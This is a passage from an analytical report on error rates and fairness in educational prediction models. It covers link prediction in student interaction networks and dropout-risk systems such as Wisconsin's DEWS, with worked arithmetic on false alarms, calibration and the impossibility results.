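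The personalised model's published accuracy of 82% doesn't match its published rates, which imply that it was right about 332 of the 382 pairs, or 87%. For the four online courses, the same calculation comes within about one percentage point of the published accuracy. If 82% is correct, the model made about 68 errors instead of 50, and it either found only about 53% of the links or wrongly predicted links for about 12% of the other pairs. It still ranked pairs better than the pooled model, with an AUC of 0.77 against 0.58, but the gain may be smaller than the rates suggest.

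This improvement came with more missed links for the Shakespeare students. Plain federated averaging caught 77% of their links and the personalised model caught 68%. In a test with about 750 links, that raises the number missed from about 173 to 240. The increase of 67 is larger than the 47 additional links caught in the campus class. However, the Shakespeare course had fewer false links, about 180 instead of 310.

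The course's AUC was 0.84 under all three methods, so the models ranked its pairs about equally well and mostly differed in how readily they predicted a link. A teacher could probably recover most of the lost links by lowering the cut-off for that course and accepting more false ones. Changing the cut-off would not have fixed the pooled model's predictions in the campus course, where it ranked pairs little better than chance.

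The gap in false positive rates between classes was 8 points under both pooled and personalised training, compared with 5 under plain federated averaging. The machine learning course had the highest rate throughout. Its false positive rate of 11% under the personalised model would have produced about 1,150 false links among the roughly 10,400 test pairs without a link. The personalised model comes closer to equal opportunity between classes, but, as Hridi and colleagues acknowledge, the results don't show that it comes closer to equalized odds.

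### Why small classes and early weeks do badly

Because federated averaging weights classes by size, the campus course has only 1.2% of the say. Suppose that the four online courses all push one of the model's parameters towards +1, and the campus course pushes it towards −1. The shared value becomes

0.988 × 1 + 0.012 × (−1) = 0.976,

whereas equal weights for all five classes would give 0.6. Pooled training has the same problem in another form. Campus pairs make up 1.2% of its examples, so a model can get most of them wrong with little effect on its total penalty.

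This can do harm because students behave differently in different courses. Hridi and colleagues compared the distributions of the six features with a standard statistical test and found that they differed between the five courses.

Size can't be the whole explanation, though. The machine learning course has 48% of the weight, yet its true positive rate fell from 81% under pooled training to 71% under plain federated averaging, while the smaller Shakespeare and composition courses gained four or five points. Besides being smaller, the campus course differs from the others because its students met in person and its test used real later links instead of randomly hidden ones. To separate these causes, someone would have to cut a large course down to 366 students and test it in the same way.

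Hridi and colleagues argue that models trained only on a small class generally do worse because they have too little data, but they report no result for such a model. Wong and Sahay don't report one for their in-person class either. The teacher of a small class therefore can't tell from these studies whether a shared model would work better than one trained on that class alone.

Mohammadiasl and colleagues did make this comparison, for the four online courses. Merging the courses raised the AUC by about 0.04 on average in the two smallest, Shakespeare and composition, by 0.02 in machine learning and by 0.01 in algorithms. A quarter of the way through the term, only the two small courses had a statistically significant gain. This supports the idea that small courses benefit most from other classes' data early on, although their gains were even larger later in the term. However, all four courses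 had at least 677 students, so even the small ones were far larger than a school class.

In the experiments by Wong and Sahay, links were predicted much less accurately for the one class of ordinary size, 87 students who met in person. Its AUC was 0.71 to 0.78, while every online course was above 0.91. Including this class did almost no harm to the predictions for the other courses. Three AUCs moved by 0.003 or less, and Shakespeare's rose from 0.911 to 0.927. Wong and Sahay attribute the in-person result to the small amount of data, but the random assignment of lab partners must be part of the reason too.

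Early in a course, the six features can be identical for every pair. In the in-person course that Wong and colleagues followed week by week, each of the 86 students has one partner after the first lab, if nobody is absent. No two students then share a contact, so for every pair five features are zero and the preferential attachment score is 1 × 1 = 1. These features therefore give a model no way to tell the pairs apart. After the second lab, about 86 of the 3,655 possible pairs have a contact in common, and the other pairs still have identical features.

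The graph neural network trained on the students' ratings did no better than guessing for the first four weeks. Its AUC then rose to 0.55 with five weeks of data, 0.66 with six and 0.75 with seven.

Accuracy did not reveal these failures. After eight weeks, the four simpler models that Wong and colleagues tried for comparison were all 93% accurate, as a program that always answered "no link" would be, but their AUCs were between 0.47 and 0.50. With five weeks of data, two of them were 87% accurate and another was 13% accurate, apparently because it had switched to predicting a link for everybody. A school that chose its model by accuracy would have picked one that predicted links no better than chance.

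### Students with few contacts

Errors also fall unevenly within a class. Suppose a sixth student, F, joins the network of five students from the last section and has no links yet. She shares no neighbours with any classmate, so the features that count shared neighbours are zero. Her preferential attachment score with C is 0 × 2 = 0. The formula for cosine similarity divides by zero for her, so a program has to substitute a value, normally 0. All six features are therefore the same for F with every classmate, and the model can't predict which one she will meet. Because most pairs with six zeros never form a link, it will usually predict that she meets nobody.

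Hiding links at random, as Hridi and colleagues did in the online courses, creates more students like F. A student with a single link has a one-in-five chance of having it hidden, and the model then has to recover that link from six zeros.

*Can LLMs Predict Academic Collaboration?* (2026) studied networks of researchers who have published together. When a researcher with one previous co-author gained a new one, the two had no co-author in common in 87% to 91% of cases, so shared contacts could not have predicted the link. For researchers with a thousand or more co-authors, the figure was 40% to 51%. Most new links without a shared contact connected different communities of researchers. A class is far smaller and denser than a scientific field, so the percentages won't carry over, but it is probably still true that the fewer people a student knows, the less the network helps predict whom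 they will meet next.

The usual test scores hide poor predictions for quiet students because they count links, and quiet students have few. Suppose 1,000 links form in an online course, 900 between active students and 100 that each connect a different quiet student to an active one. If a model predicts 85% of the first group and 20% of the second, its overall true positive rate is 78.5%, which looks good, but it misses the only link that 80 of the 100 quiet students have.

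A model can also get a high AUC just by identifying which students are active. Real links mostly involve active students, while pairs drawn at random mostly involve quiet ones, so a score based only on the number of contacts can separate the two. *Link prediction in complex networks via fusing node centrality and local similarity* (2026) reports a test on 90 networks of many kinds in which such a score reached an average AUC of 0.83. In the paper's own tests, the score's average AUC fell from 0.77 to 0.51, about the same as guessing, when the pairs without a link were as well connected as the pairs with one. None of the classroom studies made this correction, so the AUC of 0.9 often reached in online courses may partly reflect how much each student posts.

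Graph neural networks don't use the six features, but they have a related weakness. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Norm Augmented Graph AutoEncoders for Link Prediction*, studied networks of scientific papers that cite each other and found that predictions were worse for papers with few links. Their explanation starts from how such a model scores a pair. The score depends on the product

length of the first list × length of the second list × how closely the lists point in the same direction,

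where each list holds the numbers that the model has learned for one paper, and the last factor runs from −1 to 1. During training, every real link pulls on the lists of the two papers it joins, and one easy way to raise the score of a link is to make the lists longer. Papers with many links therefore end up with long lists.

If two lists each have a length of 2 and the last factor is 0.5, the product is 2 and the final score is 0.88. If one list has a length of 0.5 instead, the product is 0.5 and the score is 0.62, even though the directions match just as well. The second pair will rank lower only because one member had few links.

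Liu and colleagues lengthen the short lists by treating papers with few links as if they were also linked to themselves during training. The share of real links that the model ranked near the top rose from 59% to 71% on one network, but only from 28% to 29% on the largest. Mohammadiasl and colleagues score pairs of students with the same kind of product, so their model may well favour active students too, though nobody appears to have checked this in a class. Even if the correction gave F a longer list, it would not show which classmate she is going to talk to.

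### Pairs from different groups

Homophily, the tendency to form links with similar people, lowers the scores of pairs from different groups even if the model has no data on the groups. In a class of ten girls and ten boys, for example, any two students of the same gender might have a 50% chance of being friends, and a girl and a boy a 10% chance. Two girls would then have an average of 8 × 0.25 + 10 × 0.01 = 2.1 friends in common, while a girl and a boy would have 18 × 0.05 = 0.9. Any feature that counts shared friends will therefore tend to be lower for a girl and a boy, even if they are about to become friends.

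Saxena, Fletcher and Pechenizkiy (2022), in *FairSNA*, show the effect in a real Dutch school class with 17 girls, 9 boys and 63 links. They removed about 10% of the links at random and calculated two of the six features, the Jaccard coefficient and the Adamic-Adar index, for the missing pairs. The removed links between a girl and a boy had lower scores than those within a gender. The Adamic-Adar index was also lower for links between boys than for links between girls. Group size probably contributes to this difference, since two boys in this class can have at most seven other boys as shared contacts, while two girls can have up to fifteen other girls. Only about six links were removed, so the example illustrates the mechanism but can't measure how large the effect is in schools.

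Larger networks outside schools give a better idea of the size of the gap. *FairLP* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) tested six link prediction algorithms on data from Facebook, Google+ and a database of computer science publications. The algorithms looked good overall, with AUCs between 0.77 and 0.97. But on all three networks, all six caught links between men and women less often than links within a gender, by 19 to 30 percentage points.

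In these networks, two people of the same gender were about three times as likely to have a link as a man and a woman. Li and colleagues identify this difference in density as one cause of the errors. Their statistical evidence for this is fairly weak, since it relies on a method that infers the direction of cause and effect from the shape of the data. Their experiment is more convincing. They removed some same-gender links from the training data and added invented links between men and women until both types were equally dense. The gap in true positive rates shrank in every case, by 3% to 51%.

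After the correction, AUCs were clearly lower, ranging from 0.63 to 0.87. Using it in a school would also mean training a model on friendships that never existed, which a teacher might find hard to explain to parents.

### What fairness means for a pair

The fairness measures from the first section compare groups of students, but a link belongs to two students, who may be in different groups. Researchers therefore compare groups of pairs. Dyadic fairness, as Marey, Perez and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Bias Beyond Homophily*, describe it, aims for the same predicted likelihood of a link within groups and across them:

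P(predicted link | same group) = P(predicted link | different groups).

This is statistical parity applied to pairs. Equal opportunity for pairs makes the same comparison, but only among the pairs that really form a link:

P(predicted link | link forms, same group) = P(predicted link | link forms, different groups).

The choice between equal opportunity and dyadic fairness matters a lot when homophily is strong. In the Facebook data that Li and colleagues used, 6.4% of same-gender pairs had a link and 2.3% of mixed pairs did. A model that made no mistakes would predict exactly these shares, so it would satisfy equal opportunity but violate dyadic fairness. To satisfy dyadic fairness, it would have to predict mixed links that don't exist or miss real same-gender ones.

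Equal opportunity is therefore the more sensible test for a teacher who wants to know what will happen in a class. If the teacher wants suggestions for new study partners, there is a good argument for dyadic fairness, because the aim isn't to copy existing divisions. *Bursting the Filter Bubble* makes this argument for online social networks, warning that algorithms which favour links between similar people may increase segregation.

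Both definitions put girl–girl and boy–boy pairs into one category. In the Dutch class, this would hide the fact that the boys' links had lower scores than the girls'. Saxena and colleagues describe a finer version that calculates a separate rate for each combination of groups and measures how much the rates vary. But in a class with nine boys, some combinations will have too few links for a reliable rate.

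Homophily explains most of the unfairness between pairs, but not all of it. Marey and colleagues generated three sets of more than a thousand artificial networks each, modelled on political blogs, Facebook friendships and scientific co-authorship. They varied the size of the smaller group and the strength of homophily, then trained ordinary link prediction models on every network. They could use a network's structure alone to predict almost exactly how unfair a model would be, and a measure of homophily provided 81% to 97% of that predictive power.

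They also tested six methods designed to make link prediction fairer. None worked well on every kind of network structure, and methods that worked in one setting did poorly in another. Results differed even between networks with the same homophily, depending, for instance, on whether the best-connected people all belonged to one group. So a school can't assume that a correction that worked on Facebook data will work in its own classes, and would have to check the errors there.

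### Isolated students and project groups

The harm from a wrong link depends on how the teacher uses the predictions. If the teacher is looking for isolated students, a false link can hide one, like a false negative in risk prediction, while a missed link can make a connected student look isolated, like a false positive.

The rates for pairs can be turned into rough chances for a student. Suppose a teacher treats a student as isolated when the model predicts no links for him, and suppose the errors are independent of each other. A student who will form one, two or three links then looks isolated with these chances:

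| Links the student will form | Model catches 28% | Model catches 68% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 32% |
| 2 | 52% | 10% |
| 3 | 37% | 3% |

The pooled model would have put many students in the campus course on the teacher's list even though they were going to have study partners. Personalised training would have made the list much shorter.

For students who really are isolated, the effect is the opposite. The 1,910 scored pairs in the campus course come to about ten per student. If the pooled model's 2% false positive rate held for every pair, a student who will form no links would have an 18% chance of being given at least one false link, which would take them off the teacher's list. At the personalised model's 5% rate, the chance would be 40%. The personalised model was clearly better for the class as a whole, but it may have been worse at finding the students this use is meant to help.

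Errors aren't independent. Someone like F, whose features are all zero, will rarely get a false link, so a model should find her easily. The students it misses are more likely to be those who once had contacts. In Sahay and colleagues' data, a link lasts until the end of the course, so a student who posts in three busy threads in the first week and then goes silent keeps his contacts and his high scores. The model will keep predicting new links for him, and a teacher who relies on it may not notice that he has stopped taking part. A list of students who haven't posted for two weeks would include him.

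The graph neural network seems badly set up for finding isolated students. Mohammadiasl and colleagues write that some students remain isolated and that instructors find it hard to step in at the right time, but the weight of 20 they put on missed links pushes the model towards predicting links. A teacher looking for isolated students would prefer a few unnecessary conversations with well-connected students to a model that predicts links that don't exist. For this use, the weight or the cut-off should be set so that the model predicts fewer links.

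Unlike in the search for isolated students, a teacher forming project groups acts on the predicted links themselves. A false link can put together two students who would not have chosen each other, which may turn out well or badly. Missed links matter more here than in the search for isolated students. If the model misses mixed pairs more often, a teacher who follows it will form more groups of only girls or only boys, and the model will suggest quiet students as partners for hardly anyone. The next model would then learn from the next term's records of these groups. A later section covers what happens to students who work in predicted or assigned groups.

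### Errors by race, sex or disability

The classroom datasets contain no demographic information. Hridi and colleagues say that standard anonymisation removed it, and they list this as a limitation because it kept them from testing their models on different groups of students. Wong and Sahay chose to build their networks from interactions alone, without academic or demographic records. Nobody can therefore tell whether these models miss more links of Black students, of women in a programming course or of students with a disability. Dyadic fairness can't be calculated for these classes either, because that requires knowing which pairs of students belong to different groups.

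Leaving personal information such as gender out of the model doesn't make the errors equal. The algorithms that Li and colleagues tested used only the links, and they still missed far more links between men and women. Some students may post less because they are writing in a second language or because the forum works poorly with a screen reader. They would then have few contacts, and the models probably predict links worst for students with few contacts. The data are anonymized to protect students, so such a pattern can't be seen in them.

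Some checks need no personal data. The logs already record how many contacts each student has, so researchers could report the true positive rate separately for students with no links, with one or two, and with many. They could also count the students for whom the model missed every link, and the isolated students for whom it predicted a false one. The classroom studies from 2025 and 2026 report results only for whole courses.

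## Which groups are wrongly flagged and which are missed in failure and dropout prediction

Schools hold records of race, sex and income for the students they score for risk of failing, so a model's errors can be counted by group. That is not possible for most link prediction, because the forum logs it relies on contain none of this information. Wisconsin used these records as inputs to its model, and both academic researchers and journalists have checked which students were wrongly labeled.

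### Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System

In 2022, 94% of Wisconsin's white students graduated on time, compared with 82% of Hispanic and 71% of Black students. The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin’s Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023) describes how the state turned to prediction to close this gap. In 2011 the state's education department asked for $20 million in grants for struggling districts. The governor cut nearly $800 million from school funding, including the requested grants, and in 2012 the department began piloting the Dropout Early Warning System, or DEWS.

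DEWS estimates the chance that a student will graduate from high school on time. Perdomo and colleagues describe scores for grades 5 to 8, while the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards* page lists grades 6 to 9. The scores use the previous year's records, so the first range is probably students' grades when the data were recorded, and the second their grades when schools see the scores.

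The model has over 40 inputs, including test scores, attendance, suspensions, changes of school, race, gender, family income, the size of the school and the share of its students who are not white. Schools couldn't easily find out which demographic data it uses. The department's page lists the attendance, discipline, mobility and test data, but mentions "a combination of student demographic attributes" without naming them. According to The Markup, the department's guide for schools doesn't mention that race, gender and eligibility for reduced-price school lunches are key inputs.

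Schools see a score from 0 to 100, a margin of error and a coloured label. A student is high risk if the score plus the margin is below 78.5, low risk if the score minus the margin is above 78.5, and moderate risk otherwise. The margin is about 3 points for nearly everyone. Perdomo and colleagues compared the labels with the outcomes of about 215,000 eighth-graders in four cohorts.

| Label | Score, for most students | Share of students | Graduated on time |
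|---|---|---|---|
| High risk (red) | below 75.5 | 11% | just under 70% |
| Moderate risk (yellow) | 75.5 to 81.5 | 6% | 83% |
| Low risk (green) | above 81.5 | 83% | nearly 97% |

The labels sort students by risk with an AUC of 0.80, somewhat below the 0.86 that earlier work on DEWS had predicted. But about seven in ten red labels were false alarms (nearly three quarters, according to The Markup). Red labels also missed many of the students they were meant to find. Of every 100 students, 11 had a red label, and about 3.3 of those 11 did not graduate on time. If 10 in 100 students don't graduate on time, as in the state as a whole, red labels caught a third of them. The table's figures imply that only about 7 in 100 didn't, in which case red labels caught about half.

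Some students got no score because the state had too little data on them from the year before. The department warns schools that a blank doesn't mean a student is safe. Students who have just moved to Wisconsin would presumably be in this group, and a counsellor might want to know about them because they changed states partway through school.

Wisconsin schools can no longer see DEWS data. In September 2023, García Mathewson (2023) reported in *Dropout Risk System Under Scrutiny After The Markup Report* that the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction was studying its early warning systems and considering changes. Less than three weeks later, the department told districts that it was pausing DEWS and a related system for college and career readiness, and that the data would disappear from its dashboards on 12 October. In August 2026, its page still carried the same notice, and the future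 of both systems was undecided.

### The state's own analysis and the calibration curves

In April 2023, Markup reporter Todd Feathers published results from the department's internal 2021 analysis. The false alarm rate was 42 percentage points higher for Black students than for white students, and 18 points higher for Hispanic students than for white students.

"False alarm rate" could mean the share of flags that are wrong or the share of successful students who get a flag. The Markup seems to mean the first, since it gives the proportion of DEWS's predictions of failure that were wrong and adds that they were wrong more often for Black and Hispanic students. That is hard to reconcile with the calibration results below, which show that a low score was more often right for non-white students than for white students. The figures make much better sense as shares of the students who graduated.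 On that reading, DEWS had wrongly flagged at least 42 of every 100 Black students who graduated on time, because their rate was 42 points higher than the white rate, which can't be below zero. For all students together, the table above implies a rate of about 8%.

Perdomo and colleagues compared students' scores from the same system with their graduation rates. The department tells schools on its page that a score of 60 means that 60% of similar students in the past graduated on time. In the four year groups the researchers studied, non-white students with a score of about 60 graduated about 80% of the time. White students also graduated 80% of the time at a score of about 35.

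The scores therefore underestimated everybody's chance of graduating, but much more so for white students. A low score means high risk, so a counsellor working up from the bottom of the list would reach a white student with a score of 35 long before a non-white student with a score of 60, although both have the same chance of graduating. Perdomo and colleagues found this pattern across the whole range of scores. They also found that the scores ranked students who qualify for free or reduced-price lunches and students with disabilities as less at risk than classmates from better-off families or without a disability who had the same chance of graduating.

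The coloured labels hide part of this problem, because scores of 35 and 60 are both red. The problem matters when a school has fewer places than students with red labels and fills them by score. It also matters near the cut-off, where a white student can get a red label while a non-white student with a slightly higher score but a higher real risk gets a yellow one.

The size of the difference is uncertain for two reasons. The comparison puts Black, Hispanic, Asian and Native American students into one group, although their graduation rates differ a lot. It also pools the whole state, whereas a counsellor ranks the students of one school. Wisconsin's schools are highly segregated, and many counsellors therefore have few students from different groups to rank against each other. Perdomo and colleagues say it is unclear whether DEWS widened the gaps in graduation.

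The department's spokesperson told The Markup that the analysis wasn't racist and called it "math that reflects our systems". That reasonably explains part of the gap in false alarms, as the arithmetic below shows. It doesn't explain the calibration result, because a score of 35 for a student with an 80% chance of graduating doesn't reflect anything that happened in Wisconsin's schools.

### How both findings can be true

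The state's analysis started from students who graduated and counted how many of them DEWS had wrongly marked. Perdomo and colleagues started from students with the same score and counted how many graduated. Whether the two answers point the same way depends on the base rates. The formula for precision from the first section can be rearranged to show how:

false positive rate = *b* / (1 − *b*) × (1 − precision) / precision × true positive rate,

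where *b* is again the base rate.

Take two groups of 1,000 students. In one, 50 students will fail (a base rate of 5%), and in the other 300 will (30%). These are close to Wisconsin's rates for white and Black students in 2022, which were 6% and 29%. Suppose a model catches 70% of the failing students in each group and wrongly flags 10% of the others. In the low-risk group it catches 35 students and raises 95 false alarms, so 27% of flags are correct. In the high-risk group it catches 210 and raises 70 false alarms, so 75% of flags are correct.

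As with the two imaginary schools in the first section, when error rates are equal, a flagged student in the low-risk group is less likely to fail than one in the high-risk group. To make those chances equal, a developer has to flag fewer students in the low-risk group and more in the high-risk group. The table shows this in two steps, with the model catching 70% of failing students throughout.

| | Flags, low-risk group | Flags that are right | False positive rate | Flags, high-risk group | Flags that are right | False positive rate |
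|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal error rates | 130 | 27% | 10% | 280 | 75% | 10% |
| Halfway | 100 | 35% | 7% | 350 | 60% | 20% |
| Equal precision | 70 | 50% | 4% | 420 | 50% | 30% |

The middle row has the same pattern as Wisconsin. Successful students in the high-risk group are nearly three times as likely to get a false alarm as those in the other group (20% against 7%). But flagged students in the high-risk group are more likely to be heading for failure (60% against 35%), so the model still does not flag that group readily enough compared with the other.

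Wisconsin could not have used one set of scores both to correct the fault that Perdomo and colleagues found and to close the gap in false alarms that the state found in 2021. Correcting the fault would mean moving down the table, so that more non-white students and fewer white students got a red label, and the false alarm gap would probably grow. Closing the gap would mean moving up the table, which would push non-white students further below equally at-risk white students on the list.

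### The impossibility results

Two proofs show that this conflict isn't limited to Wisconsin or to any one model. Chouldechova (2017) used the formula above in a study of a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. If two groups have different base rates and a flag is right equally often in both, they can't have both the same false positive rate and the same true positive rate.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result for scores, where no cut-off is needed. They asked for three things at once:

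- The scores are calibrated in each group.
- Students who go on to fail have the same average score in both groups.
- Students who go on to succeed have the same average score in both groups.

The reason these clash fits in a few lines. Let *x* be the average risk score of the students who fail and *y* the average score of those who succeed. If the scores are calibrated, they add up to the number of failures, so the average score in the group equals the base rate:

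*b* × *x* + (1 − *b*) × *y* = *b*, and therefore *y* = (1 − *x*) × *b* / (1 − *b*).

Suppose a model's risk scores are calibrated in each group, so that 30% of students given a score of 0.3 fail, and that students who fail have an average score of 0.6 in both groups. If 5% of one group and 30% of the other fail, the students who succeed have an average score of 0.02 in the first group and 0.17 in the second, about eight times as high. These two averages can be equal only if the groups have the same failure rate or the model predicts perfectly. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that even approximately meeting all three conditions (calibration, equal average scores for students who fail, and equal average scores for students who succeed) requires nearly equal failure rates or nearly perfect predictions.

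The proofs show that some gap must exist when base rates differ, but a real model can have a much larger gap than they require, and DEWS was not calibrated in the first place. The 42-point difference between two rates also isn't enough to work out how much of the gap comes from base rates. That depends on the two rates themselves and on how many failing students the model catches in each group.

### Virginia's community colleges

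Bird, Castleman and Song (2023), in *Are Algorithms Biased in Education?*, found the same two opposing patterns in one dataset and explained why they trusted one more than the other. They built two models for Virginia's community colleges. One predicts whether a student will finish a course with at least a C, and the other predicts whether a student will earn a degree or certificate within six years. Each uses nearly 300 inputs, excluding race. They tested the course model on 754,209 course enrolments from 2019 and the degree model on 62,618 students who started in 2012 or 2013.

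By the usual measures, the course model was more likely to flag Black students than white students, whether or not they passed. It correctly flagged 52.4% of white students who failed or withdrew, and the rate for Black students was 15.1% higher. The published figures imply that it also wrongly flagged about 14% of white students who passed and about a fifth of Black students who passed. Bird and colleagues note that other researchers have taken similar figures as a sign that models would send more help to Black students.

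Comparing students with equal scores gave the opposite result, with white students passing more often than Black students at nearly every score. Among the 30% of enrolments with the lowest scores, 53.8% of white students and 47.2% of Black students passed. A college that offered tutoring to this 30% would give some places to white students who needed them less than Black students just above the cutoff did.

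Bird and colleagues simulated swaps to estimate how many places were at stake. In each swap, they dropped the selected white student with the best score and added the Black student with the worst score among those not selected. They stopped when the selected Black and white students passed at the same rate. If the college helped the bottom tenth, the swaps would increase the number of Black students selected by 23.3% and reduce the number of white students selected by 14%.

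This procedure probably overstates the problem, because it compares averages. Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated and a college helps everyone with less than a 50% chance of passing. If most of the Black students below that cutoff have a 20% chance and most of the white students a 40% chance, the averages will differ even though the same cutoff applies to everyone, and the simulation would still start swapping. The evidence for the direction of the bias in the course model is stronger, since the bias appears at nearly every score. In the degree model, the two groups had similar results in the lower half of the scores. Only 4.1% of white students and 3.4% of Black students in the bottom 30% earned a degree, so the averaging could account for much of that gap.

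The size of the bias in the degree model also depended heavily on the cut-off the college chose. The bias was nearly four times as large when only the bottom tenth of students counted as at risk as when the bottom half did. At the bottom-half cut-off, the swaps would add 4.4% more Black students. An audit at one cut-off can therefore miss a problem that appears when a college with a smaller budget uses the same scores to flag fewer students.

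Bird and colleagues (*Journal of Policy Analysis and Management*, 2025) suspect that the colleges' records predict success less well for Black students. The AUC was 3% lower for them in the course model and 1.5% lower in the degree model. The bias was more than twice as large among first-time students, about whom the colleges know little, as among returning students, and Black students had shorter enrolment histories on average. Having too few Black students in the training data was not an important cause of the bias.

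### A national sample of college students

In *Inside the Black Box*, Gándara, Anahideh and colleagues (2024) used a survey that followed 15,244 Americans who were in tenth grade in 2002, and included only those who went on to a four-year college. They used four kinds of model to predict who would have a bachelor's degree eight years after the expected end of high school, based on 27 inputs including race, grades and family background. The models were right about 77% of the time. The table gives the error rates of one of them, a random forest. The table's last column can be calculated from the other three.

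| Group | Earned no degree | Wrongly flagged, of those who earned one | Missed, of those who did not | Flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 27% | 6% | 73% | about 63% |
| White | 28% | 12% | 65% | about 53% |
| Hispanic | 37% | 21% | 28% | about 66% |
| Black | 44% | 19% | 33% | about 74% |

Black and Hispanic students who earned a degree were more likely than white graduates to be wrongly flagged. White and Asian students who dropped out were about twice as likely as Black and Hispanic dropouts to be missed. But flags were correct more often for Black students than for white students, as in Virginia.

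These gaps look too wide to come from differences in base rates alone. White and Hispanic students differ by only 8 points in the share who earned no degree, but by 37 points in the share of those students the model missed. Asian and white students failed about equally often, yet the false alarm rate was twice as high for white students. When Gándara and colleagues put Asian and white students in one category and everyone else in another, the comparison hid substantial differences between the groups within each category. The white and non-white curves from Wisconsin may hide similar differences.

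The rates for the smaller groups are less reliable. Gándara and colleagues split the data into training and test students thirty times, and the results for Black and Hispanic students varied much more between splits than those for white students. The main results also leave out every student with a missing survey answer, and these students' outcomes may well be harder to predict.

Most earlier studies also found more false alarms among racially minoritized students. Yu and colleagues (2020), cited by Gándara and colleagues, compared sources of data and found a higher false alarm rate for Black, Hispanic or international students with every source except records of clicks in the online course platform.

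### Mathematics in middle and high schools

Jeong and colleagues used models to predict whether a student would be in the top or bottom half in ninth-grade maths. One dataset covers about 3,000 students at ten private middle schools, and the other covers more than 20,000 students at 940 high schools. Here, a false alarm is a student the model puts in the bottom half who ends up in the top half.

In the high school data, the model wrongly placed 37.1% of successful Black, Hispanic and Native American students in the bottom half, compared with 20.9% of successful white and Asian students. It missed 17.6% of struggling Black, Hispanic and Native American students and 30.4% of struggling white and Asian students. Its accuracy was 75% for both groups. In the middle school data, the false alarm rates were 27.6% for Black, Hispanic and Native American students and 20.5% for white and Asian students,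 but the test sets contained only about 130 students from each group, too few to rely much on the difference.

The base rates also differ in the high school data, where 57% of white and Asian students and 38% of Black, Hispanic and Native American students were in the top half. To test whether this explained the errors, Jeong and colleagues removed low-scoring students from the second group until both groups succeeded equally often. The gap in false alarms shrank from 16 percentage points to 11, leaving rates of 26.7% and 15.3%. They take this as a sign that something other than base rates is involved.

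That may be right, but the test can create a gap of its own. Suppose that two students from different groups with the same past grades used to have the same chance of reaching the top half. Removing the low scorers from one group raises that chance for a student in that group with those grades. A model that doesn't use race can't account for this and will underestimate the student's chance. At least some of the remaining 11 points could come from the removal itself.

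### A university where base rates point the other way

Anderson and colleagues provide a clearer case of errors that base rates don't explain. They tested five models on 14,706 students who enrolled at a university in the southern United States between 2006 and 2012. The models predicted graduation within six years from students' first-year grades, credits, finances and activities, and did not use ethnicity or gender.

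All five models missed white students more often than other students, by about 3 to 4 percentage points, and wrongly flagged them less often, by 2 to 3.5 points. The differences were small but statistically significant in every model.

About 44.5% of white students at this university graduated, compared with about 47% of all other students. Asian students, 62% of whom graduated, raised the second figure. By the arithmetic above, a calibrated model would tend to flag white students slightly more often than the others and miss fewer of them. The models flagged white students less often and missed more of them, so they probably overestimated white students' chances of success. If advisers call the students who are flagged, white students heading for failure lost out because they were less likely to get a call.

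The results for other groups were less consistent. Two of the five models had false alarm rates 2 to 3 points higher for Hispanic students than for others. For Black students, none of the differences was significant, although their graduation rate, 38%, was the lowest of any large group. Overall AUCs were about 0.80, and training a separate model for each group didn't improve them.

Anderson and colleagues don't know how much unfairness is acceptable in a model that advisers use, and they had no data on whether gaps of this size would change how many students graduate.

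### Studies that leave the direction open

Hutt and colleagues took 41,359 college applications and sorted the applicants into five types by social background. They trained one model on all the applicants, tested it on each type, and found that ABROCA, a fairness measure, was similar across the types. ABROCA is the area between two groups' ROC curves, which plot the model's true positive rate against its false positive rate at every possible cut-off.

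A small area means that the model can separate successes from failures about equally well in both groups. Like the AUC, it doesn't show the error rates at the cut-off a college uses. Two groups with the same curve can still have different error rates. For example, the model could catch 50% of the students who fail and wrongly flag 10% of those who succeed in one group, but catch 80% and wrongly flag 30% in the other. The study is good evidence that no type of applicant was much harder to rank than the rest, but its summary doesn't include false alarm or missed-student rates by applicant type.

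Mathematica's *Identifying Students At Risk Using Prior Performance Versus a Machine Learning Algorithm* compared a machine learning model with simple flags based on students' past results. The simple flags were as accurate as the algorithm for some purposes. Both methods were less accurate for Black students, so a school can't count on avoiding unequal errors by choosing the more transparent one. Lower accuracy doesn't show whether wrong flags or missed students were more common.

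### Income, disability, sex and language

Most of this research is about race, and there is less evidence on other groups. The best figures on income and disability come from Wisconsin, where the scores ranked poorer students and students with disabilities behind others with the same real risk. As with race, these students can also have a higher false alarm rate, and they probably did if they graduate less often than others. Perdomo and colleagues did not publish the false alarm rate for these groups.

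Models flag boys more often than girls, partly because boys graduate less often. When Perdomo and colleagues trained their own model on Wisconsin's data, nearly 63% of the students it rated in the top 11% for risk were boys. At the university that Anderson and colleagues studied, 42% of men and 50% of women graduated. Three of the five models in that study wrongly flagged men more often than women, by just under 2 percentage points, and the other two showed no significant difference.

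Language appears in these studies mainly as a clue to race. Jeong and colleagues found that first language was among the five features that best revealed a student's race, so a model without race as an input can still pick up some of the same information. They report errors by racial group, so their results don't show whether a student still learning English is misjudged more often than a fluent classmate of the same race. The Ontario college's model, covered in a later section, does allow a comparison of international and domestic students. Brookings names rural background, gender and socioeconomic status as other likely sources of biased predictions, but its own study covered only race.

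### Who loses when the flag brings help

The harm from a false alarm depends on how the flag is used. AERA's *Algorithms Used by Universities to Predict Student Success May Be Racially Biased* reports an example from Gándara and colleagues. If a college used such a model for admissions, false alarms could lead it to reject Black and Hispanic applicants, but if it used the model to offer support, they could lead it to give these students more help.

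Counsellors in Wisconsin schools mostly used the labels to decide which new ninth-graders to look at first. But middle schools in Racine once used the same labels to choose students for a "Violence Free Zone" programme, which included sending disruptive students to a separate classroom. For a Black student who was going to graduate anyway, a red label would have meant an unnecessary conversation with a counsellor, and in Racine possibly time out of class.

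Which of the two comparisons matters more to a school depends on how the flag affects students. If the school has a fixed number of places in a helpful programme, it should ask whether any student it left out was at higher risk than one it admitted. Comparing students at the same score, as Bird and colleagues and Perdomo and colleagues did, answers that question. If the label itself does damage, the school should ask how many students who would have done well receive it, and the state's 2021 analysis is the relevant comparison. If the flag both decides who gets a place and does damage as a label, the school needs both comparisons.

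The last column of this table assumes that a flag brings help and that the help is worth having.

| Study | More false alarms | More missed students | If the flag brings help |
|---|---|---|---|
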